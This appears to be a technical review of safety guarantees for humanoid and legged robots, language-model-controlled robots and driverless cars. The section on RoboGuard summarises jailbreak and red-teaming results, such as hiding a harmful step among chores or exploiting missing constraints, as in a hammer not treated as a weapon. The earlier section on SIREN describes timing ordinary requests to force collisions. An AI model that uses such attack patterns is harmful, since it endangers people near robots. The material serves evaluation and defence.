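Neither failure refutes the theorem. In the first, the filter takes over when the index is already well above zero, but the theorem covers only robots that start in the safe region. Bao and colleagues' mathematical argument for a collision also starts with the index well above zero. In the second, the optimisation has no solution, but the theorem assumes that it has one. Both failures are possible because these filters account for only the next command. A filter can prevent an immediate collision by moving the robot into a posture from which it can't avoid the next one.

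### How many failures a search finds

To find such requests automatically, Bao and colleagues built a tool called SIREN. It tries requests in simulation and concentrates on ones similar to those that cause a failure or come close. They compared it with random search on situations from SPARK that they already knew to be vulnerable, with 125 trials for each situation. SIREN found 3,277 failures and random search found 1,760. A search took about an hour on average.

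The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives 35 situations, five for each filter, but the results table lists 40. The table's success rates, 65.5% for SIREN and 35.2% for random search, match 40 situations with 125 trials each. The abstract reports that SIREN found three times as many attacks as the baseline, but the body reports 1.86 times, which matches the totals. The totals also include cases in which the robot only got stuck, so they are not counts of collisions.

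The random search may be the more worrying result, because it shows that a user could cause a failure by accident. In these situations, more than a third of randomly chosen requests led to one. Starting near obstacles did not help either search method, which suggests that refusing requests close to obstacles would still let many dangerous ones through.

Bao and colleagues write that they can't estimate how likely a given task and environment are to allow an attack. They assume the attacker knows the filter and its exact settings, the obstacles' positions and the original task. They did not test a complete robot, whose errors in locating itself and the obstacles might spoil an attack or make the collision worse. They say the filters they tested are still going through industry validation and don't yet come with humanoids by default.

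An earlier study, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026), found collisions without any attacker when more obstacles were put around a simulated G1. With five obstacles, the robot had no collisions under the control barrier function filter. With 15, it was in collision for 35 simulation steps, and with 30, for 106. Some other filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15, so chance probably played a large part. The software also repeatedly reported "No Solution", but Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often.

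*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that its optimisation always had a solution in practice, because the robot's upper body could perform the task in many ways. This result covers only the motions the researchers tried, which may not include the ones an attacker would choose.

Bao and colleagues suggest forbidding users to insert requests into tasks the robot has already scheduled. This would make an attack much harder to time, but it would also make the robot somewhat less flexible. It wouldn't remove the weakness, because an ordinary schedule could still happen to put two tasks in a bad order. They also consider a monitor that halts the robot on contact, but a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall over.

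### Filters that look ahead

The more thorough remedy is a predictive filter. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that such a filter accepts a command only if the robot would still have a backup path to a safe state afterwards. If the robot can stand still and the obstacles don't move, the simplest safe state is being stopped clear of them.

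In the example above, a hand moving at 100 cm/s that can decelerate at up to 500 cm/s² needs 10 cm to stop. A predictive filter would therefore start braking by the time the hand was 15 cm away, to leave the required 5 cm. The filter has no escape rate to set, but it depends on an accurate figure for the hand's maximum deceleration.

Planning ahead takes computing time. The filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026), which stops a four-legged robot from stepping on objects, plans five footsteps ahead but produces only three plans a second. Something rolling towards the robot at 1 m/s would travel 33 cm between plans.

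Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore combine a slower look-ahead filter with a fast one that considers only the present moment. They rolled balls at a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and at a G1, and recorded how often each robot avoided them:

| Test | Look-ahead filter only | Fast filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one slow ball | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one fast ball | 60% | 30% | 100% |
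| Go2, two balls | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, one ball | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The look-ahead filter failed because it updated too slowly. The fast filter failed because it did not look far enough ahead and its model of the robot ignored the motors' limits, much like the filters that Bao and colleagues attacked.

The combination did at least as well as either filter alone in every test. However, the percentages are round, so each test probably had about ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The robot also failed in a fifth of the trials with three balls, despite the theorem. Nobody chose the balls' paths to defeat the filter, so these are not worst-case results.

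### Filters trained against an adversary

Another approach is to work out in advance which states a robot can escape from. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, define a value V(x) for each state. It is the safety margin that the best possible controller could maintain forever from that state, against the worst disturbances within a stated limit. If V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee safety. In a simple version of their filter, a command is acceptable only if, whatever the disturbance,

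V(next state) ≥ β · V(x), where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1

An acceptable command always exists, because the best possible controller keeps the margin at V(x) or higher, so its command passes the test. Any command that passes leaves V at zero or above, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The filter therefore never leads the robot into a position where the optimisation has no solution.

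Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with many joints, so Oh and colleagues approximate it with neural networks, training one to control the robot and another to push it over. In 50 simulated trials, the second network pushed a Go2 with up to 50 newtons of force, and the filtered robot never fell. The robot stayed safe in 38% of trials with a simpler filter that switches to a backup controller at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter.

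By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 6%, but only against that network. It was trained to push against many different controllers, and an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the finished filter might do better. Oh and colleagues did calculate the worst disturbance for each filter separately on a much simpler system, a pendulum that must stay upright. Their filter and two older designs survived all 20 of those trials.

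*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) measures safety by the total effort an adversary would need to cause a crash while the robot follows a fixed backup behaviour. A robot walking away from a nearby box scores well because it would take a lot of pushing to turn it round. If the robot starts with a score of at least D and the disturbances add up to less than D, the filter provably keeps it safe. The guarantee therefore covers a brief, violent push, as long as the total stays below D.

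In hardware tests where a small drone kept turning unexpectedly towards a Go2, the new filter had the best safety record of those compared. The measure that So and colleagues use also had to be learned with neural networks, and they acknowledge that the proof doesn't automatically extend to the learned version.

A filter can also fail by stopping the robot from finishing its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, built a filter that keeps the robot in states from which it can still reach its goal and remain safe there. They tested it on a simulated Go2 that had to jump a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it. In 1,000 attempts, an ordinary avoidance filter kept the robot safe 85.6% of the time but got it safely across only 0.7% of the time. The new filter got it safely across 86.9% of the time.

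The theorem in *Winning a Won Game* covers every disturbance within the stated limit, yet the robot failed in 13.1% of attempts. Unless those attempts began in positions from which no controller could have prevented failure, the cause must be errors in the learned values. This gap between theorem and system is larger than the one caused by rounding errors in image certificates, where the verified calculation was close to the real one.

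All these filters came out before SIREN, and their developers tested them with pushes, moving obstacles or latency, not with sequences of ordinary requests to a humanoid's arms. Bao and colleagues expect that only a filter that plans ahead and always has a safe command available would remove the weakness, and they consider building one for humanoids an open problem.

### Predicting failures without a robot

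Testing more of these filters on hardware would be slow and would break robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a tool that tries to predict where a robot that acts on camera images will fail before anyone runs the test. RoboART uses an image generator to change one thing in pictures from normal operation, such as the lighting, the background or whether a person is standing nearby. It then measures how unfamiliar each edited picture is to the robot's own neural network.

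The tool predicts a success rate from this by setting a threshold for "unfamiliar". If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, it sets the threshold so that 35% of normal pictures count as unfamiliar. If 90% of the edited pictures then exceed that threshold, the tool predicts a 10% success rate.

Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on real robots, under twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one control program and 19 for another. The tool correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand close by. In the trials, the new table height cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

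They then collected extra training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions. This raised the success rate in those conditions by a factor of two to seven, and also helped in conditions where they had collected no new data.

The method can help a developer decide what to test first, but its errors of 10 to 19 points are far too large to support a safety guarantee. It would also probably miss the failures that SIREN finds, because those depend on the arm's posture and speed and can occur when the scene looks normal to the camera.

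## Logic-based guardrails for robots run by language models

A motion filter that prevents collisions can still let a robot park in front of a fire exit, because the filter's inequality has no term for exits. Rules about what a robot may do matter more when a language model turns any request a person types into a plan. RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues' guardrail, checks these plans before the robot carries them out.

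### From a general rule to a checked plan

Before deployment, a developer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot and general rules in plain English, such as never blocking an emergency exit. While the robot operates, RoboGuard reads the robot's world model, a graph of the regions and objects around it.

In the first stage, a language model reasons step by step from the rules, the description and the world model, then writes constraints specific to the scene. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. This model never receives the user's request, so a cleverly worded request can't make it relax the constraints.

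The second stage is an ordinary algorithm that checks the proposed plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the algorithm replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted.

Suppose a building has two rooms, an office and a lobby, and the emergency exit is in the lobby. The language model might forbid one action:

G ¬wait(lobby)

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never wait in the lobby. Now somebody gets the robot to propose this plan:

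goto(office), goto(lobby), wait(lobby)

The algorithm converts the constraint into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan one action at a time and rejects it if wait(lobby) appears. It then searches for a similar plan that the automaton accepts, such as goto(office) followed by goto(lobby).

The new plan satisfies the constraint, but it leaves the robot standing in the lobby, where it blocks the exit. The language model should have written

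G (in(lobby) → F in(office))

where F means "eventually". Whenever the robot is in the lobby, it must later go to the office, so the algorithm would have to add a return trip.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem that RoboGuard's output always obeys the written constraints is true almost by construction, since the algorithm outputs only plans the automaton accepts. So even an attacker who completely controls the planning model can't make RoboGuard output a plan that breaks a written constraint.

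The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraints capture the rules, and it applies only to the plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that such logic covers symbolic actions but not the robot's continuous motion. A robot can obey goto(office) and still hit somebody on the way, so it would also need a motion filter.

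In simulation, the share of attacks that got past RoboGuard rose from 2.3% to 3.8% when the attack program had access to the constraints, and to 5.2% when it also had access to the world model. An attacker who knows the constraints can look for a harmful plan that none of them forbids.

One such gap was that no constraint treated the hammer as a weapon. Hiding the user's request from the first stage probably makes these gaps more likely, because the language model has to anticipate every harmful use of every object in the scene without knowing that the user has asked for the hammer.

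Another experiment shows how much RoboGuard's safety depends on its first stage. In office-building scenes, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the normal version, and 12.8% succeeded when the researchers removed the first stage's step-by-step reasoning. The second stage was the same in both versions, and the theorem applies equally to both.

### The 35 physical trials

The clean record on the physical robot is even weaker evidence than an upper bound of about 8% suggests, because the 35 requests were rewordings of only seven behaviours. RoboGuard's constraints depend on the scene, not the wording, so a gap that lets one version of a request through may well let the others through. If all versions of a request succeeded or failed together, the experiment would amount to seven trials, and the upper bound would be 35%.

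### Retests by other researchers

Three other groups tested RoboGuard in 2026, and most of their results were worse.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with 70 attack requests, and four succeeded. With so few requests, the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 14%, so this doesn't contradict the original 2.3%. Seven succeeded when the attack program had access to the constraints, the reasoning behind them and the verdict on each action. The researchers also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hide one harmful step among ordinary chores, and nine of these succeeded.

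They traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a wrong constraint. In one case, the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and the language model had written a constraint that forbade the robot to switch the oven off. RoboGuard enforced that constraint exactly as the theorem guarantees, so it would have stopped the robot from making the kitchen safe.

In another case, the constraints forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not removing it from its outlet. They even required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it. The first-stage model isn't supposed to see the request, so this requirement may mean that the retest gave it more information than the original design allows.

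In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five kinds of attack to disguise 300 dangerous household instructions, such as ones that could cause fires or electric shocks. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 harmful instructions, each with a matching picture, and recorded whether the robot's model agreed to them.

| Test | Attack success without RoboGuard | Attack success with RoboGuard |
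|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Taheri and colleagues, repeat of the original test | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues, longer instructions | 100% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Yeke and colleagues, automated rewording | 81.1% | 31.1% |
| Yeke and colleagues, harmful requests phrased as harmless | 94.4% | 94.4% |

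The last row points to a vocabulary problem. An instruction must be translated into the robot's commands before RoboGuard can check it, and Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" or "violently" could be lost in translation. If the only command is pour(kettle), no constraint on the plan can distinguish hot water from cold.

These figures don't fairly measure RoboGuard as its developers intended it to be used. Yeke and colleagues had to supply the rules and world models themselves, and no robot moved in their test. Household tasks also involve many more hazards than driving around an office. But anyone using RoboGuard on a new robot would have to adapt it in much the same way.

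The household result is also hard to interpret. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the episodes, so its interventions could have lowered the harm rate by at most 18 points, but the rate fell by 24. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, which steers the robot away from harm even when the guardrail misses a violation at first. But they define a miss as an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes, which doesn't fit that explanation, so part of the drop may have another cause.

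Attack success rates alone can make a guardrail look better than it is. RoboSafe, another guardrail, checks each action just before the robot performs it. It cut the rate of harm in the same test to 5.8%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. RoboGuard let through every harmless request in Yeke and colleagues' test, though it made safe household tasks take almost three times as long.

### Whether the logic helps

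Taheri and colleagues also tested a simpler defence with no formal logic, in which a language model checks the whole plan and sends it back for revision. Three of the 70 original attacks got past this defence, compared with four for RoboGuard. On the longer instructions, 14 of 97 got past it, compared with nine for RoboGuard. Neither difference is large enough to show that one defence is better. Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard and a safety prompt from Google performed about equally well overall.

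On this evidence, RoboGuard's proved second stage has not made robots measurably safer than having a language model review the plan would, but it does make failures easier to diagnose. When a harmful plan gets past RoboGuard, an engineer can read the constraint that should have stopped it, while there may be nothing comparable to correct when a language model wrongly approves a plan.

### How well language models write specifications

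Errors like the one about the oven are common when language models translate English into formal notation. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, models translated English into a language for planning problems. Most of the translations were well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The reviewers caution that most of their main findings rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

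Temporal logic may be easier. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that recent models, shown only a few examples, were accurate enough to be useful in practice. But for one requirement, they often wrote "if" and "then" the wrong way round. Take the rule that the robot must stop if an alarm sounds:

G (alarm → stop)

The reversed version, G (stop → alarm), lets the robot keep driving during an alarm and forbids it from stopping at any other time. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used requirements from two aerospace systems and found that GPT-4o missed timing conditions that the text only implied. GPT-4o also misread "unless" as a plain "not" where the word meant "until something happens".

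The wrong rounding constant in Cryspen's cryptographic specification was an error of this kind, but a reviewer could find it by reading one file. RoboGuard writes new constraints for each scene while the robot is working, so nobody can review them all in advance.

One remedy is *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which adds a step that either accepts a translation or abstains, and limits how often it accepts a wrong one. This would combine well with RoboGuard's theorem. If at most 2% of scenes had faulty constraints, no attack could produce a harmful plan in more than 2% of scenes, because attackers can't influence the constraints. However, the robot would have to wait for a person whenever the translator abstained. The limit would also apply only to scenes like those used to set it, and "faulty" would have to include missing constraints. For example, a correctly translated rule about weapons wouldn't prevent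 harm with a hammer if nobody had thought to include hammers.

### Successors to RoboGuard

In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, several of whom developed RoboGuard, call for layered guardrails that take account of context. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," Hamed Hassani, one of those developers, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

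Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, takes this approach. It splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and works out a safe goal from the rest. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans step by step, while a language model checks every result. None of the attacks succeeded, not even those by the program that could see RuleGraph's internal decisions. On the longer instructions, RuleGraph refused the harmful part and completed the rest 83.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for RoboGuard, which accepts or rejects an instruction as a whole.

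No theorem guarantees RuleGraph's safety, however. It had no failures in 97 test instructions, which puts its failure rate below about 3%, but only for attacks like those in the test. All its checks ran on the same language model, so they may miss the same attacks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that even models from different companies can share training data and design choices, which makes it hard to ensure that a guardrail fails independently of the planner it checks.

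*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend the guarantee to the first stage. In its system, CORE, a model uses camera images to decide which areas are unsafe, such as the floor around a warning sign. CORE marks these areas on a map, and a control barrier filter keeps the robot out of them. The theorem allows for the chance that the model overlooks a hazard. Given detection rates measured on 100 images, it guarantees that the robot will stay safe on at least 90% of its journeys.

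In simulation, CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 tasks designed to lead the robot into danger. On a real four-legged robot, it did so in 13 of 15. That is below 90%, but 15 trials are too few to show that the guarantee failed. The failures occurred because CORE either misjudged what was dangerous or put it in the wrong place on the map. As with RoboGuard, none came from enforcement.

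A 90% guarantee is much weaker than "always", but it covers the step where RoboGuard failed. The guarantee also depends on the 100 images, which came from the same environments as the experiments, so a developer who wanted to use CORE in a different building would have to measure the detection rates again.

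## The provable safe distance for driverless cars

The hazards on CORE's map don't move, but a driverless car has to deal with other drivers, so nobody can prove that it will never be in a crash. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, it may have no escape if the driver alongside swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aimed to prove only that the car will never cause a crash. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

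"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because road testing would take too much driving. It estimates that human driving causes about one death per million hours and sets a target of one per billion. It also estimates that showing a car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving (the rule of three gives 90 billion), and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

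RSS expresses five driving rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule has the simplest formula.

### Deriving the following distance

Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a throughout that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

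During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' total distances:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough to rule out a collision as long as the front car brakes harder than the rear one. In that case, once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

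Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, during which it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 31.5 m before it brakes and 136.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 56.3 m, so the safe distance is about 111 m.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. Once the response time is over, it brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it starts at a safe distance and always does this, it never hits the car in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that this reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now. The formula already accounts for braking to a full stop, so the car avoids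 the problem that the humanoid robots had because their filters considered only the next command.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for software that controls moving objects. They also proved that a collision is possible at any shorter distance. Their proofs cover cars following each other and cars meeting head-on. They left sideways movement to future work, and their model of motion omits tyre friction.

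### Worn tyres and icy hills

If the proved distance is the smallest that works, it leaves no margin for a wrong assumption. Suppose worn tyres cut the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car. The car now needs about 157 m, so the proved distance is 45 m short. In the worst case, it hits the stationary front car at 16.5 m/s, or 59 km/h. Even if it doesn't accelerate during the response time, it hits at about 31 km/h.

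An error about the front car's braking matters less than one about the rear car's. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises by 11 m, and even if it could stop instantly, the distance would rise by only 56 m. But the safe distance keeps growing without limit as the rear car's braking gets weaker. At 1 m/s², roughly what a car might manage on ice, the rear car would need 520 m.

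*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes conditions that break the assumptions. Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, funded the work and employed Weast. One such condition is a downhill slope, where gravity works against the brakes. In the example above, a 5% slope would raise the safe distance to about 127 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. Brakes fade when they overheat, and water from a puddle can also weaken them. The front car may also stop faster than its brakes allow, for example by hitting a boulder.

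They calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. Braking is in g (about 9.8 m/s²), and each row uses the weakest braking in its range.

| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.5g | Front car brakes at up to 1g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1g | 664 m | 695 m |
| 0.1–0.3g | 306 m | 338 m |
| 0.3–0.4g | 68 m | 100 m |
| 0.6–1.0g | 9 m | 41 m |

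Sometimes no distance is enough. In one of their examples, the front car slides down an icy valley, partway up the other side, and then backwards into the car behind.

They also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. The two cars can then collide while both are still braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the rear car brakes at 1g and the front car at 0.3g at most, the original formula allows a gap of zero, but the cars need 1.4 m. The 2017 proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Strauss and Mitsch state it explicitly.

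As a remedy, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills, each with its own limits and proof. Engineers could then test the worst case of each set on a track. The car would still have to recognise which set it was in, with some probability of error. If it missed a patch of ice, it would follow limits that had been proved safe only for roads without ice.

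### Errors in what the car sees

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes RSS as a method for the planning system and says the industry still has to find an equivalent for perception.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that if the vehicles work and other drivers stay within the assumed limits, only a sensing failure can lead to a crash. Weast proposes giving the car two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could drive enough hours within months to check one system's failure rate. Weast calls the combined system 10,000 times safer than a human driver,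 but the paper's figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving implies it would be 2,000 times safer.

The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, an assumption that did not hold for the 27 separately written programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment. Heavy snow, for example, can blind cameras and lidar at the same time. If just 1% of the camera system's failures coincide with a failure of the other system, both fail together once in a million hours. Weast notes that a million cars with that accident rate would have one accident every hour, which society might not accept.

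### Searching for crashes in simulation

Several groups have used search programs to make simulated cars crash or come too close to others, and judged the results by the RSS rules. The cars ran other software, so these searches don't test the RSS theorem, but they do show how often the rules assign fault to somebody else.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained a program that controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in an approaching car's sensors. They ran 1,000 of its action sequences. When the program was rewarded for any collision, it mostly found crashes in which the car had behaved properly under RSS. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. When the reward required the car to drive improperly, the car did so in every crash, usually for more than a quarter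 of the run. One of these crashes was actually caused by a perception error, because sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Corso and colleagues used only the distance rules of RSS and left out its duty to evade. Under full RSS, a car that could have swerved safely would share the fault, so their count of blameless crashes may be too high.

In a second test, with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian getting too close to a car, typically one that had already stopped. With an added reward for variety, the search found 15 failures of that kind, four in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely.

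Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated road users to cause crashes with a neural-network planner in recorded city traffic. They then calculated whether a careful driver could have avoided each crash, using three definitions of "careful":

| Reference driver | Share of crashes it would have avoided |
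|---|---|
| RSS | 97.1% |
| Model in a UN vehicle regulation | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

A driver following RSS would therefore have crashed in 2.9% of cases, and in about 0.7% at least one of the other models would have avoided the crash. Xiao and colleagues write that the models differ mainly in how hard and how soon the driver brakes. So whether a crash counts as the car's fault can depend on a braking figure that someone chose. The results also depend on the type of road, and at German roundabouts the UN model would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes.

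Other searches look for broken rules instead of crashes. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) let two other cars manoeuvre freely on a simulated highway while an optimiser looked for the worst violation by the car under test. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) ran up to 10,000 simulations in which a pedestrian learned to get closer to a car than the RSS distance.

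The second set-up made violations easy. The pedestrian could move at 10 m/s, about the speed of an Olympic sprinter, and the car could detect objects only within 10 m. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Karunakaran and colleagues treat the share of successful runs as the probability that the car meets its specification. But this share depends on how long the pedestrian has been trained, so it can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

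Strauss and Mitsch connected testing to the proof more directly. They used the proved model to derive a monitor that raises an alarm when a car's behaviour departs from the model. In one simulation, a rear car with faulty software accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised the alarm early enough that braking could still have prevented the collision. A monitor could also detect a front car braking harder than the model allows, but by then the gap might already be too short to avoid a collision.

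Crashes that aren't the driverless car's fault still hurt people, such as a pedestrian who walks into a properly driven car. The theorem puts no limit on how often these crashes happen, but crash records from working fleets such as Waymo's can measure their frequency.

### Who should choose the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, b_max, but say that allowing for unlimited braking would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would block normal traffic. Weast adds that a car that must never hit the one in front would have to keep its distance as if every car ahead had a race car's brakes. They instead write the assumptions down as numbers that people can debate, adjust to local driving habits and set by regulation.

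This answer works well for assumptions about other drivers, since society has to decide how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving. It works less well for b_min, because a regulator can prescribe a braking figure but can't make worn tyres meet it. That figure has to come from maintenance and tests. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could apply its brakes from time to time to check them.

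Cautious assumptions require longer gaps between cars, which reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane with gaps of 111 m carries about 930 cars an hour. With the 157 m needed for worn tyres, it carries about 670. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a braking figure chosen so that the safe distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres. Its values give a gap of about 53 m at 30 m/s, which would let a lane carry about 1,850 cars an hour, but they assume that the rear car reacts within 0.6 seconds and always brakes at 6 m/s² or more. A rear car that braked at only 4 m/s² would need 99 m.

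Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel, write in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* that RSS tends to be too conservative. They tested a modified safe distance on motorway driving recorded in Shanghai. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that a driver-assistance system based on a mathematical safety model could prevent most serious crashes without reducing traffic flow, because it wouldn't slow all traffic indiscriminately.

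### RSS and IEEE 2846 in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye's model contributed to IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE. IEEE (2022) describes the standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers ways to choose and check values for those assumptions, according to IEEE (2024).

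In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. The working group's eight voting companies included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

Researchers still use RSS, often as a benchmark, as Xiao and colleagues did. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Delay is a concern there because an extra tenth of a second of response time would add almost 6 m to the 111 m in the example. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, estimates braking limits from recorded vehicle paths instead of fixing them in advance. This makes the predictions more realistic, but it would be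 a risky way to set b_max for a guarantee, because drivers in ordinary traffic rarely brake as hard as they can.

IEEE 2846 covers the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, according to the working group's page, *WG*. It does not cover a car's own worn tyres, although in the example they caused a larger error than a front car with unexpectedly good brakes.

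## Waymo's crash record and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how often they crash. Unlike the proof about following distances, this record includes crashes that someone else causes. By Waymo's figures, its taxis are in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be over the same distance. In the 2025–26 school year, the taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some did so after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

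### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The operator of a driverless car must report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't report crashes to the police, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag. It calculates the human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

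It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The comparison also depends on whether we count crashes or crashed cars. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. When a Waymo taxi collides with somebody else's car, Waymo's total includes only the taxi's miles, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of one crashed car per 100 miles. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make Waymo look twice as bad as it is.

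By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events, on the assumption that the rate for human drivers is known exactly.

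| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
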